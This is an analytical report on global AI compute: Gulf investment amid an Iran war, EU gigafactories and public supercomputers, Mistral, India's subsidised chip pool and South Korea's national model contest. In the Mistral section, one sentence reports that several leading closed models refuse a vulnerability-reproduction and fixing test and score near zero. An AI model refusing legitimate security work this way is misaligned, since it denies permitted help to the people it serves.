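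The stake and the conflict of interest it creates are well documented, despite the White House's denial. No public evidence shows that anyone traded the stake for chips. Saudi Arabia, which does not appear in the reports about World Liberty, got approval for the same number of chips on the same day as the UAE. That weakens the case that the payment decided the November 2025 approval, but it is less relevant to July 2026, when only the UAE got an exemption. The decision to overrule staff is as consistent with a reward for wartime help as it is with the Democrats' explanation.

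More evidence may come out in 2027. *‘Lawyer up’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House on 3 November, which will let them issue subpoenas from January. Representative Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, has already told Trump's sons to preserve documents about their World Liberty stakes (International Business Times, *‘Blatant Criminality’*). The most useful records would be messages between World Liberty, the White House and the Commerce Department before each approval. A long fight over the documents is likely, because the White House has warned that such investigations could themselves be criminal, a claim legal experts called dubious.

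### The Iran war and the supply of Gulf money

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined parts of the AI supply chain and considered Gulf capital the most exposed of them to a long war with Iran. Oil and gas profits feed the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds, and the war had mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still export more than 5 million barrels of oil a day by pipeline, but 20 million had passed through the strait each day before the war. The funds might also choose safer investments. They could sell other assets to keep buying AI shares, but that would be risky.

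Reuters reported that three Gulf states were reviewing how to use their funds to offset war losses, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Brookfield confirmed its data centre venture with Qatar would go ahead.

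The funds kept investing. MGX co-led OpenAI's round a month after the war began, and in May both MGX and QIA put more into Anthropic. The May round shows a faint sign of caution, in that MGX was no longer a co-leader and Anthropic's list of significant investors left out QIA, which it had included in February. But the round was more than twice as large as February's, so a fund could have invested the same amount as before and still ranked lower among the investors. Neither fund has published how much it invested.

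A complete stop to Gulf investment would slow the laboratories more than it would slow the construction of data centres. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to exceed $1 trillion a year soon, so the Gulf's tens of billions are a few per cent of the total. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon pay for much of the rest from their own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on outside investors, but they could raise money from far more of them after a stock market listing.

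## Europe's public supercomputers, AI gigafactories and Mistral

European buyers generally don't need an American licence for AI chips, and BIS named no European country in its November 2026 rule. Even so, Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031. European governments are trying to raise that share with public supercomputers and subsidies for much larger private sites called AI gigafactories. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, is building its own data centres.

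### Why Europe has so little compute

Lack of money is probably the main reason Europe has less frontier-scale AI compute than the United States. The largest buyers of AI chips are American cloud companies that pay for them from their profits, and Europe has no comparable company. European start-ups also raise much less than American ones. Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026 was the largest by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. OpenAI had raised about 35 times as much in March, at $1.15 to the euro.

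Electricity is expensive in Europe, but this raises the cost of a training run only modestly. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put companies' electricity prices at two to three times those in the US. Such prices would add $8–16 million to the rent of around $190 million for the example run of 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also build where power is cheap, which may be why most European AI compute is now in the Nordic countries.

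Getting a grid connection is a bigger problem. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that data centres in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin waited an average of seven to ten years for one, while a chip is useful for frontier training for only about four years. Europe 2031 suggests building on old industrial land in countries such as Germany and Poland, where some sites already have connections of about a gigawatt.

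Demand for large clusters is weak too, because few European companies train large models. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute in about nine days. Most other European companies can pay for American models over the internet, and the compute behind those models may be anywhere.

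### JUPITER and the AI factories

Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER, is at a research centre in Jülich, western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an ordinary processor with a chip about as fast as an H100. Half of its funding came from Germany and half from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments.

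EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It is also setting up 19 "AI factories", centres attached to supercomputers that give start-ups and small companies computing time and free technical help. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion.

A developer that had all of JUPITER to itself could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilisation, but nobody gets the whole machine for that long. EuroHPC and Germany each allocate about half of the time, mostly through calls for proposals, which reviewers rank. AI developers compete with climate scientists, physicists and biologists for the same chips. EuroHPC has a quicker procedure for companies that want to do AI work, but when it introduced this in 2025 the limit was 50,000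 chip-hours per project, and the example run takes 70 million. Larger awards can last up to a year. A third of JUPITER for a full year would be enough for the run, but all other users would then lose a third of their time.

Shared machines are also poorly suited to long training runs. Users submit jobs to a queue, and a job typically has to end within a day or so. A developer can save the model and continue in the next job, but may have to wait for thousands of chips to become free at once. Computing time is fixed in advance, but a developer whose run fails halfway needs more at short notice. The experiments before the final run are also hard to describe in a proposal a year ahead. Once the model is finished, the developer needs other chips to serve it to the public.

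Smaller models are still feasible, and Swiss researchers trained one, called Apertus, on a public supercomputer. The AI factories are also a reasonable way to support fine-tuning, since 50,000 chip-hours is nearly enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion new tokens.

The United Kingdom has a similar but smaller system. Its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 GH200s and would take about 18 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Dawn, in Cambridge, started with about 1,000 Intel chips. In January 2025 the government promised to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030, which would be enough for frontier-scale runs by today's standard if much of it were in one place. Britain also takes part in EuroHPC. In 2025 the government offered up to £2.5 million over three years for a British "antenna", a small centre linked to an AI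 factory elsewhere (DSIT, *Apply to become an AI Factory Antenna*, 2025).

### The gigafactory plan

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal call followed on 30 July 2026. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that this was more than half a year late, and that the Commission had meanwhile cut the planned public money from €20 billion to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least another €20 billion.

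The EU and 18 member states will not own the sites. Companies will form consortia to build and run them, and the governments will jointly buy computing time. Public money can cover up to a third of the cost of the computing equipment, half of it from the EU and half from national governments, according to EuroHPC's June slides, which were preliminary. There are two sizes of site. The chip counts, EU funding and countries below come from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*:

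| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for opening, per project | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Main participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
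| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

If all seven projects go ahead, the EU will pay €1 billion for the opening phase and €4 billion for the expansion. Only the first billion is secure. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, and national governments will match only what the EU provides. So bidders can count on about €2 billion of public money, a fifth of the advertised total.

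At the beginning of December 2026, EuroHPC had not chosen any gigafactory sites, and bidding was still open. The original deadline was 12 November. EuroHPC has since given bidders for medium sites until February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November it also extended the deadline for large sites. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Winners then have up to 18 months to open a site and up to 12 more to expand it, so if EuroHPC signs the contracts in mid-2027, the first sites should open by the end of 2028 and reach full size by the end of 2029.

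Some bids look firmer than others. Spain's includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS and Telefónica. In Germany, the construction company Hochtief lost two partners, Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos, a few weeks before the deadline, according to Presse Augsburg. A Czech company, České Radiokomunikace, is already building a data centre near Prague that it intends to run whether or not it wins. That is good for Czech compute, but it suggests that some of the subsidised capacity might be built even without subsidies.

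*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other firms want to spread one gigafactory over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Such a network could serve users well and draw on several power grids. It would be much worse for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between all its chips. EuroHPC seems aware of this problem, at least within one country. According to its June slides, a bid with several sites in one country had to put at least 75,000 chips at one of them, and governments would buy computing time only at that site.

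### What a gigafactory could train

How much a gigafactory could train depends on whether its chips are counted as H100 equivalents or as physical chips. EuroHPC's June slides gave the minimum numbers in H100 equivalents, so 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, drawing only about 80 MW, would be enough for a large site. News reports usually describe 100,000 of the newest chips, which would have two and a half times the computing power of those 40,000 GB300s.

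The budget fits the second reading better. If €2 billion of public money covers a third of the equipment at a large site, the equipment costs €6 billion, or about $6.9 billion. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 for each GB300 at its site near Paris. At that price, $6.9 billion would buy about 115,000. At 40% utilisation, the time for one run of 10^26 FLOP would be:

| Stage | Chips | Days if they are H100s | Days if they are GB300s |
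|---|---|---|---|
| Medium site at opening | 25,000 | 117 | 46 |
| Large site at opening | 40,000 | 73 | 29 |
| Medium site after expansion | 75,000 | 39 | 15 |
| Large site after expansion | 100,000 | 29 | 12 |

Any of these sites could train a frontier-scale model by today's standard, provided one developer had all its chips for the whole period. That would be a big step up from JUPITER for European developers. But the governments will buy computing time for universities, ministries, start-ups and many other users, so a gigafactory could have some of the same allocation problems as a public supercomputer.

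The leading laboratories will be much further ahead by then. The seven gigafactories together would have at least 600,000 chips. Even if all of them are GB300s, that is about 1.5 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute only doubles each year, which is slower than its recent growth, it will have about 28 million H100e at the end of 2029. A large gigafactory at full capacity would then have less than 1% as much compute as OpenAI.

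This comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission isn't trying to build a European OpenAI at each site. But it presents the gigafactories as places to train frontier models, and they are far too small to keep up with the leaders. They could probably produce good models some way behind the frontier, and they could run many copies of open-weight models for European users.

### Will anyone use the chips?

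A data centre usually needs an anchor customer, one that commits to a large part of the capacity before construction so that banks will lend. Critics of the gigafactories argue that nobody in Europe has enough demand to be one. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

The Commission and EuroHPC answer that the public sector will be the anchor customer. France has promised to order €100 million of computing time for its administrations, hospitals and researchers from a gigafactory on its territory. Guaranteed orders reduce the risk for investors, but they are small compared with the sites' capacity. At $2.74 per H100-hour, €100 million buys about 42 million hours, which 75,000 H100s would deliver in a little over three weeks. The full €2 billion of public money for a large site would rent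 100,000 H100s for slightly less than a year, or the same number of newer, more expensive chips for much less time. Private customers would have to fill most of the site in the other years.

EuroHPC's June slides described another way to fill the space, in which a consortium could sign up an "international hyperscaler" as an anchor customer and let it keep operational control of its own capacity. An EU-controlled company would still have to lead each consortium, and EU law would have to govern the consortium's data and operations. Amazon or Microsoft could easily make a gigafactory profitable, but the EU would then be helping to pay for a site that partly serves the American companies whose dominance it wants to reduce, much as the Gulf states host compute for them. How far this happens will depend on the final contracts.

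Chips also age fast. If a consortium opens a site in late 2028 with chips released in 2027, those chips will have perhaps two and a half years left for frontier training. The EU's purchasing terms partly address this, because governments pay only once a site works, and the private owners keep the chips and bear the risk that they lose value. Bidders can also choose newer chips for the expansion. However, each bidder has to offer public users a price per chip-hour for the entire contract. Governments could therefore end up paying more than the market price if rents fall as chips age, or less if rents keep rising, as they did in 2026 even for six-year-old chips.

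Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, also points out that the chips will still come from America. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, following the EU's trade deal with the United States. The Commission argues that steady demand from the gigafactories will help European companies design their own AI processors in the long run. This seems optimistic, because the June slides only encouraged bidders to consider European hardware, mainly for the expansion and where it is competitive. A consortium competing on price and performance has little reason to choose an unproven chip.

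### Mistral's data centres

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the European developer closest to the frontier. Samsung led its September 2026 funding round, which valued the company at more than €21 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, led the round a year earlier. Nvidia, several American investment firms and the French state bank Bpifrance also own shares.

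Mistral used to rent most of its compute, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants it to eventually rely entirely on capacity it builds itself. Its main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 GB300s there, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. These chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, which gives the site more AI computing power than JUPITER. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 84 days.

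Mistral is also investing €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden and wants a total of 200 MW in Europe by the end of 2027, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. Quartz reports that the French site has a capacity of 44 MW. At that site's power per chip, 200 MW could power about 63,000 GB300s. If Mistral keeps to its schedule, it will have more compute than a large gigafactory needs at its opening, and will have it about a year sooner.

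Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $38 billion, more than Mistral was worth in September. Mistral therefore sells some of the capacity in advance, in what it calls European Compute Units. Customers commit for around five years with no early exit, and Mistral can use the commitments to raise money (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The first five customers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

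Mistral's customer commitments are the kind of anchor demand that critics say the gigafactories lack, but they are only limited evidence of a market. Stanciuc notes that ASML is also an investor in Mistral and that Caisse des Dépôts is state-owned. Nobody has published the size of the commitments.

### Mistral's models and the frontier

Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026 and published the weights later that month. The model is a mixture of experts that has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. It trained the previous model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

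The length of the run is not public, but the two formulas give a plausible range for its compute. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 3,800 of these chips deliver about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on 100 trillion tokens. Training on a more typical 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and less than a month. Mistral Large 4 therefore probably took between a tenth and a third of the compute of a frontier-scale model. The Paris site alone has more than three times as many chips as Mistral used for this model, so a larger run should be possible if Mistral can spare the chips from serving customers.

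In a blind test that Mistral ran with the company Surge AI, professional annotators rated the code of five models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it:

| Model | Developer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 4.22 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | Mistral (France) | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 3.59 |
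| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 3.40 |

On this evidence, Mistral has caught up with good Chinese open-weight models but not with the best closed ones. The gap to the frontier is probably larger than the ratings suggest, because Anthropic had already released a newer model, Opus 5.5. Mistral chose which tests to publish, and the small differences between its model and the Chinese ones may not mean much. Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then fixing software vulnerabilities. But several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result is better evidence of the model's usefulness for security work than of its general capability.

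Mistral's results are in line with its training compute. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a developer with a third to a tenth of the leaders' training compute should be about four to eight months behind them. Staying that close is an achievement, because Mistral has much less compute than the leaders for experiments. Its models show that Europe can train a competitive open-weight model on a few thousand chips, without waiting for the gigafactories.

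Mistral has more independence than most developers outside the United States and China. It runs its own data centres under European law, and customers can download its model weights and use them without the company. But its chips are American, and a change in BIS's rules could stop it from buying more. In August it announced that it would offer GLM-5.2 alongside its own models, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*.

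### Europe's share in 2031

Europe 2031 projects that the continent's AI data centres will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5%. France would have 37% of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The United States would have a little under 70% of the world's compute, China about 15%, and all other countries about 11%.

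The forecast starts from about 30 GW worldwide at the beginning of 2026 and reaches about 370 GW by 2031. It assumes that annual growth slows from a factor of 2.2 now to 1.25, mainly because ASML can make only a limited number of the machines that print advanced chips. There should be about 700 of these machines by 2031. Europe 2031 calculates that if half of their capacity went into AI chips, they could produce 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast total is within what the industry could physically make.

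For Europe, it added up existing and announced data centres of at least 10 MW and assumed that companies will build most of what they have announced. That assumption may well be too generous, because grid connections are slow and such projects often slip, but the list also leaves out unannounced projects. The current share is also uncertain. If the world's total more than doubles during 2026, Europe's 2 GW at the end of the year will be about 3% of it, not 5%.

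Even with 600,000 GB300s in total, the seven gigafactories would draw only about 1.2 GW, so private projects would have to supply nearly all of the 21 GW.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path on which Europe reaches 15% of world compute by 2031. That is about 56 GW, 35 GW more than in the main forecast. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost around $1.3 trillion, which European governments couldn't pay, so the plan relies partly on making Europe more attractive to American AI companies. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. The argument is weaker if American companies own many of the chips, though Europe could still regulate the sites and would have ASML's machines to bargain with.

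## State compute and national models in India and South Korea

India and South Korea both spend public money on chips so that domestic companies can train their own language models. India pays part of the rent when start-ups and researchers use privately owned chips. South Korea buys chips itself and has lent some of them to a few teams competing to build a national model. Both countries can currently import Nvidia's chips without an American licence, so money, power and delivery times limit them more than export law does.

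### India's subsidised pool

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million rupees). It sets aside ₹4,563 crore for compute and ₹1,971 crore for developing models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Its compute pool had more than 45,000 chips by June 2026. Abhishek Singh, who heads the mission, expected about 100,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026).

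Cloud companies bid to supply these chips at a fixed hourly price, and the Indian government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. The government doesn't own the chips, whereas EuroHPC buys its supercomputers. Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity* reports that Indian officials chose to rely on cloud companies because they expected state data centres to take longer to build.

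The usual price is about ₹65 per chip-hour, or $0.74, but this is an average across more and less powerful chips. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports bids of about ₹150 for high-end chips. A 40% discount brings that to ₹90, or roughly $1. An H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed deals in October 2026, so the Indian price is very low if users can get the chips.

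The pool's chip count includes chips that suppliers have promised but not installed. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The IndiaAI Mission had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, less than 4% of its budget, according to veda.ng (2026), a personal website that relies on parliamentary answers.

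Government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, start-ups and small companies had 76, and researchers and students had 36, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Companies that want to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt, go through a separate selection process. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reports more than 500 proposals and 12 winners in the first two phases.

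This pool is largely separate from the gigawatt data centres that Google, Reliance and other companies are planning in India. If all 45,000 chips were H100s, they would draw about 63 MW, a sixteenth of the power of one such site. Singh wants India to become the "inferencing capital for the world", and the government has offered foreign companies a tax holiday to build there. Those sites will mostly run models for paying customers worldwide, and Indian start-ups have no right to cheap computing time on them.

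### Sarvam and the case for an Indian model

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, was the first company the government chose to build a language model. It was one of 67 applicants and got 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. At ₹150 per GPU-hour, this costs about $30 million, of which a 40% subsidy would cover $12 million. The government paid its share to the cloud companies and gave Sarvam no cash.

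Sarvam published the weights of two models in early 2026. According to daily.dev's *Open sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the smaller has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, and the larger has 105 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion. The larger model is a mixture of experts, and if it uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a frontier-scale run. If it used all of them, training would have taken 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

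Sarvam's chips could have delivered 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation, about 30 times what the final run used. Experiments, the smaller model and reinforcement learning must have used some of the difference, but a shortage of chips probably didn't limit the size of the final run.

On general tests, the 105-billion-parameter model is roughly level with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both released in the first half of 2025. It does better on tests in Indian languages, where Sarvam reports that it has the best results of any model.

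Its critics ask what this adds to existing open-weight models. The question became more awkward in November 2026, when Sarvam launched Token Factory, which sells access to DeepSeek, Kimi and other open models. According to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026), co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the service runs on chips Sarvam obtained privately and that the company is still developing its own models. Sarvam had just released an improved version of its 105-billion-parameter model.

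Kumar's answer addresses the misuse of subsidies but not the value of the models. Sarvam matched DeepSeek-R1 about a year after R1 became free to download. Training R1 further on 200 billion tokens of Indian text would take 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the estimated compute for Sarvam's run. The fairest test would compare Sarvam's model with an R1 trained this way.

Other arguments for training a model from scratch are stronger. Many foreign models split words in Indian scripts into more tokens than English words, which makes answers in those scripts slower and more expensive. A company that trains its own model can choose a vocabulary that avoids this, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* lists such work among its improvements. Open licences are also getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models has to negotiate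 with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3 (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). Training from scratch has also taught Sarvam's engineers how to run a training job on 4,096 chips, which few people outside the United States and China have done.

Other teams in the programme have been slower. In May 2025 Soket AI promised a 120-billion-parameter model within a year. In November 2026 it presented EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same time ZenteiQ presented models with 2 and 5 billion parameters, trained on Google's TPUs. These models may well be useful in offices that can't connect to the internet, one of the uses the government has in mind, but they are not an attempt to reach the frontier.

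### South Korea's competition

South Korea announced its national model project in June 2025. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams about every six months and give more chips to the rest until two were left.

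Kan and colleagues put the whole project's budget at about $350 million. In the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, much of it books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It offered each team about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

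Judges gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user opinions. In January 2026, LG came first, and NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry had planned to keep four teams, but it also removed Naver because Naver's entry broke the rule that teams must train their models from scratch.

Under this rule, a team may copy the design of a foreign model but must train all the parameters itself, starting from random numbers. The ministry said Naver had fine-tuned overseas models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Kan and colleagues describe a narrower violation, in which Naver took its vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. These are separate networks that turn pictures and sound into input for the language model. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

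The rule makes sense for a programme meant to teach companies every step of training. But the government did not clarify how it applied to borrowed components until after the teams had submitted their models, so Naver had some grounds for complaint. The ministry then offered a place to a new fourth team. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, got the place.

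### The elimination of Motif

Motif then built the best model in the competition by the usual international measure, and the judges eliminated it. The measure was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming in one score. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores, and The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) names the models:

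| Team | Model | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world at the time and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif had 768 B200 GPUs, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all its compute for the model, including experiments, would cost about $15 million. Model size did not determine the ranking either, since Motif's and Upstage's models were less than half the size of LG's and SK Telecom's. SK Telecom (2025) reports that its first-round entry already had 519 billion parameters and used 33 billion per token.

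Motif's benchmark lead was too small to offset its last-place scores in the user evaluation and expert review. Benchmarks carried the most points, but only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on them. The gap was 5 points in the user evaluation and 2.4 in the expert review, which put Motif a combined 7.4 points behind the leaders in those two categories.

The ministry defended this by pointing to practical use. SK Telecom already offers its models to many customers, and Upstage has connected its own to the web portal Daum. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) adds that the index can change a lot depending on which tests it includes, and that the judges also used a separate Korean benchmark covering language, culture and safety.

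These are reasonable things to measure, but the method was weak. Users knew which company had made each model, so a famous name could have helped. Experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which a conglomerate will nearly always beat a start-up. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but in October only the other three teams remained in the competition. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif will have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

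By then the government had doubts about its project. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials considered the original target harder to reach after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The two finalists are due in February 2027. The government plans to start a separate programme for frontier models a month later, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times that of the competition. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone would use the competition's winners if the new programme succeeded.

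### Where the 260,000 chips are

In October 2025 Nvidia and the South Korean government announced that the country would get about 260,000 of the company's chips. Lee (2025), in *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to power national AI expansion*, reports that Korea had about 65,000 AI chips before that. The plan runs to 2030, and a year later most of it was still only an intention:

| Buyer | Planned chips | Position in autumn 2026 |
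|---|---|---|
| Naver | 60,000 | Company's own plan |
| SK | 50,000 | Services to start in stages from 2029 |
| Samsung | 50,000 | To be installed over several years |
| Hyundai | 50,000 | Details still to be decided |
| Government | 50,000 | 13,100 in service |

These details come from documents that the ministry gave to parliament, summarised in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026). The four companies' 210,000 chips are 81% of the total. The ministry has no agreement with any of the four companies and got the figure by adding up what they had announced.

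In October the government said it had secured about 35,000 of its 50,000 chips, but that count included everything it had ordered, converted into B200 equivalents. In November the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said 21,000 had been secured and the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027, according to 양 (2026), in *정부 "젠슨 황 사임에도 엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 예정대로"*. The remaining 15,000 of the 50,000 are meant for a planned National AI Computing Center. The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* (2025) reported that the first 13,000 chips were originally in addition to the 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, but the government now counts them as part of that total.

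The South Korean government keeps its AI chips in the data centres of private cloud companies. Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao host those it bought in 2025. For 2026 it signed contracts worth 2.08 trillion won ($1.5 billion) with Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for 9,704 newer chips, of which 27% had arrived by 8 October. The hosts receive the right to use some of the chips instead of a fee. 이 (2026) reports in *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU 사업 사용권 1576장 확보* that Naver Cloud will run 4,120 of the new chips until 2031 and may itself use 1,576 of them, more than a third.

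Many of the chips that South Korea's government lends out sit idle. The share in use rose from 27% in March 2026 to about 52% in September. Large companies used 81% of theirs but universities only 42%, according to ServerNews' *Южная Корея раздала более 10 000 ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Low prices may partly explain the idle chips. Universities pay nothing and companies pay 5 to 10% of the market rate, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea begins rollout of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs under 260,000-unit plan*, so keeping chips between experiments costs them little. Indian start-ups still pay at least 60% of the bill, which gives them more reason to return chips they don't need.

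A shortage of skilled staff is probably another reason. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which Korean AI companies rated staff shortages 4.25 out of 5 as an obstacle and compute shortages 3.62.

### Memory chips as bargaining power

South Korea can offer Nvidia high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which India cannot. AI chips need HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. SK hynix is Nvidia's largest memory supplier, and in June 2026 both companies said supply was struggling to keep up with demand, according to TradingPedia's *Nvidia Deepens South Korea Ties With AI Chip Deals Push* (2026). India is building chip factories too, but the largest, Tata's plant in Gujarat, will use much older technology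 that isn't suitable for AI processors.

In July 2026 Nvidia and the SK Group, which controls SK hynix, announced an initiative worth more than $500 billion that covers both memory supply and data centres (Nvidia, 2026). SK hynix will supply and help develop Nvidia's next memory chips, and its sister company SK Telecom will build a site of up to 2 gigawatts with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A month earlier, Bae had said that Nvidia would give Korea top priority for supply, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

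It is hard to tell how much the memory makers have helped Korea get chips. Nvidia has not published any guarantee of chip numbers or delivery priority. Kan and colleagues think Nvidia probably got favourable memory prices and large commitments for 2027 in return, in which case SK hynix's shareholders are partly paying for Korea's access. Deliveries don't look especially fast either, since 1,016 of the B300s that the government ordered in June 2026 are not due until February 2027.

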